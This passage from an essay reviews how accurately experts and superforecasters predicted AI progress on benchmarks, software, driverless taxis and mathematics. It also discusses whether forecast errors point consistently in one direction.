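Of the three domains where forecasts clearly missed, software was the one where AI was strongest and the only one where scores fell below the forecast. Some forecasters argued that developers trained specifically for SWE-bench and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Computer-use scores started at only 24.5% and beat the forecast by more than 12 points. For Cybench, Epoch AI suggests that some people ignored the trend because the tasks seemed hard, and that others thought companies would be reluctant to publish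 high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The same people made less accurate forecasts on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's results

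The Forecasting Research Institute has compared AI with other technologies. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Outcomes are known for 38 of the 172 questions.

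Experts had given the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Three of the questions were about scores on MATH and two language benchmarks, MMLU and QuALITY. The largest surprise was gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

In climate technology, by contrast, forecasters overestimated progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that every new technology advances faster than people expect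 would have made them less accurate.

Across all 38 questions, the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. This result gives some support for starting a forecast about a slow domain with that domain's own record, but it is less informative about domains where a new technique has just arrived.

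Experts in the institute's more recent surveys still underestimated progress in software. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. But the jump was smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while earlier models had together solved three.

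In another survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Forecasts for driverless taxis and mathematics

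The institute's panel has also forecast the use of driverless cars, which depends on roads, factories and regulators. These cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, while the superforecaster Dan Mayland expected 2.2%. Reynolds interviewed Mayland about his reasoning in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

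Mayland's figure assumes that the share doubles every year, and the experts' figure requires it to triple. He thinks other forecasters may assume that driverless taxis will spread about as quickly as AI advances. In his view, AI's abilities build up unused because companies can use them only as fast as they win approval in each city.

Mayland was more optimistic than the panel about mathematics. He gave AI a 40% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, while the median expert gave it about 20%. He gave only 2% for 2027 because the prize's rules require two years to pass after publication. Neither the taxi forecast nor the one for 2030 has come due, but they show how a forecaster can be optimistic about AI without raising the estimate for every domain.

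Forecasting is itself a domain where AI was weak. In 2022, Steinhardt noted that AI systems were far worse than people at predicting events, as they had been at the MATH benchmark a year earlier. He asked whether they could improve as fast at forecasting, and apparently they could not. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a later disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two.

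In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result that favours Cowen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what the benchmark's market scores measure. The market questions come with a market price, and by August no forecaster in the test had reliably beaten it. If the claim of parity holds, AI took about four years from Steinhardt's question to match superforecasters, whereas its score on MATH rose from 7% to 50% in less than one.

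### Whether the errors point the same way

Forecasters have often underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in robotics. This pattern is less informative than it seems, because it groups domains by how much progress they turned out to make. Suppose five of ten domains will gain 2 points in a year and the other five will gain 18. A forecaster who cannot tell which are which predicts the average gain of 10 points for each. That forecast will be 8 points too low for every fast domain and 8 points too high for every slow one, although it has no bias overall.

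Sorting domains by what people knew beforehand is more useful. AI scored low on MATH in 2021 and on computer use in late 2024, and progress on both beat the forecasts. Robotics was also weak in 2016, but forecasts for it were too optimistic. Software was already strong in late 2024, yet progress fell short of expectations in 2025 and then beat them in 2026. Neither a low starting score nor recent success reliably predicted the direction of the error.

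The record also contains fewer independent cases than it appears to, because MATH and MMLU feature in both Steinhardt's contest and the institute's tournament, and the same few language models produced most of the surprises in text, mathematics and programming. Those surprises are closer to one large error about language models than to a dozen separate ones. The record has hardly any forecasts for domains where AI had been weak for decades and which had no popular benchmark. The Manifold market is one such forecast. It resolved NO after trading at 26%, and a single result like that can't show whether the traders judged well.

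Applying one domain's rate of progress to another can also cause errors. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She estimated that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, based mainly on a study of one image-recognition task. According to the retrospective, the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the higher one by 243. Applying software's growth rate to music transcription could instead produce an overestimate.

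Such errors are a reason to widen forecasts, but not to raise the estimate for every weak domain. The MATH forecasters would have been less wrong if they had kept the same central estimate but assigned a higher probability to a jump. For music transcription, a wider forecast would allow for both several years of little change and a sudden gain from a dataset unknown to outsiders.
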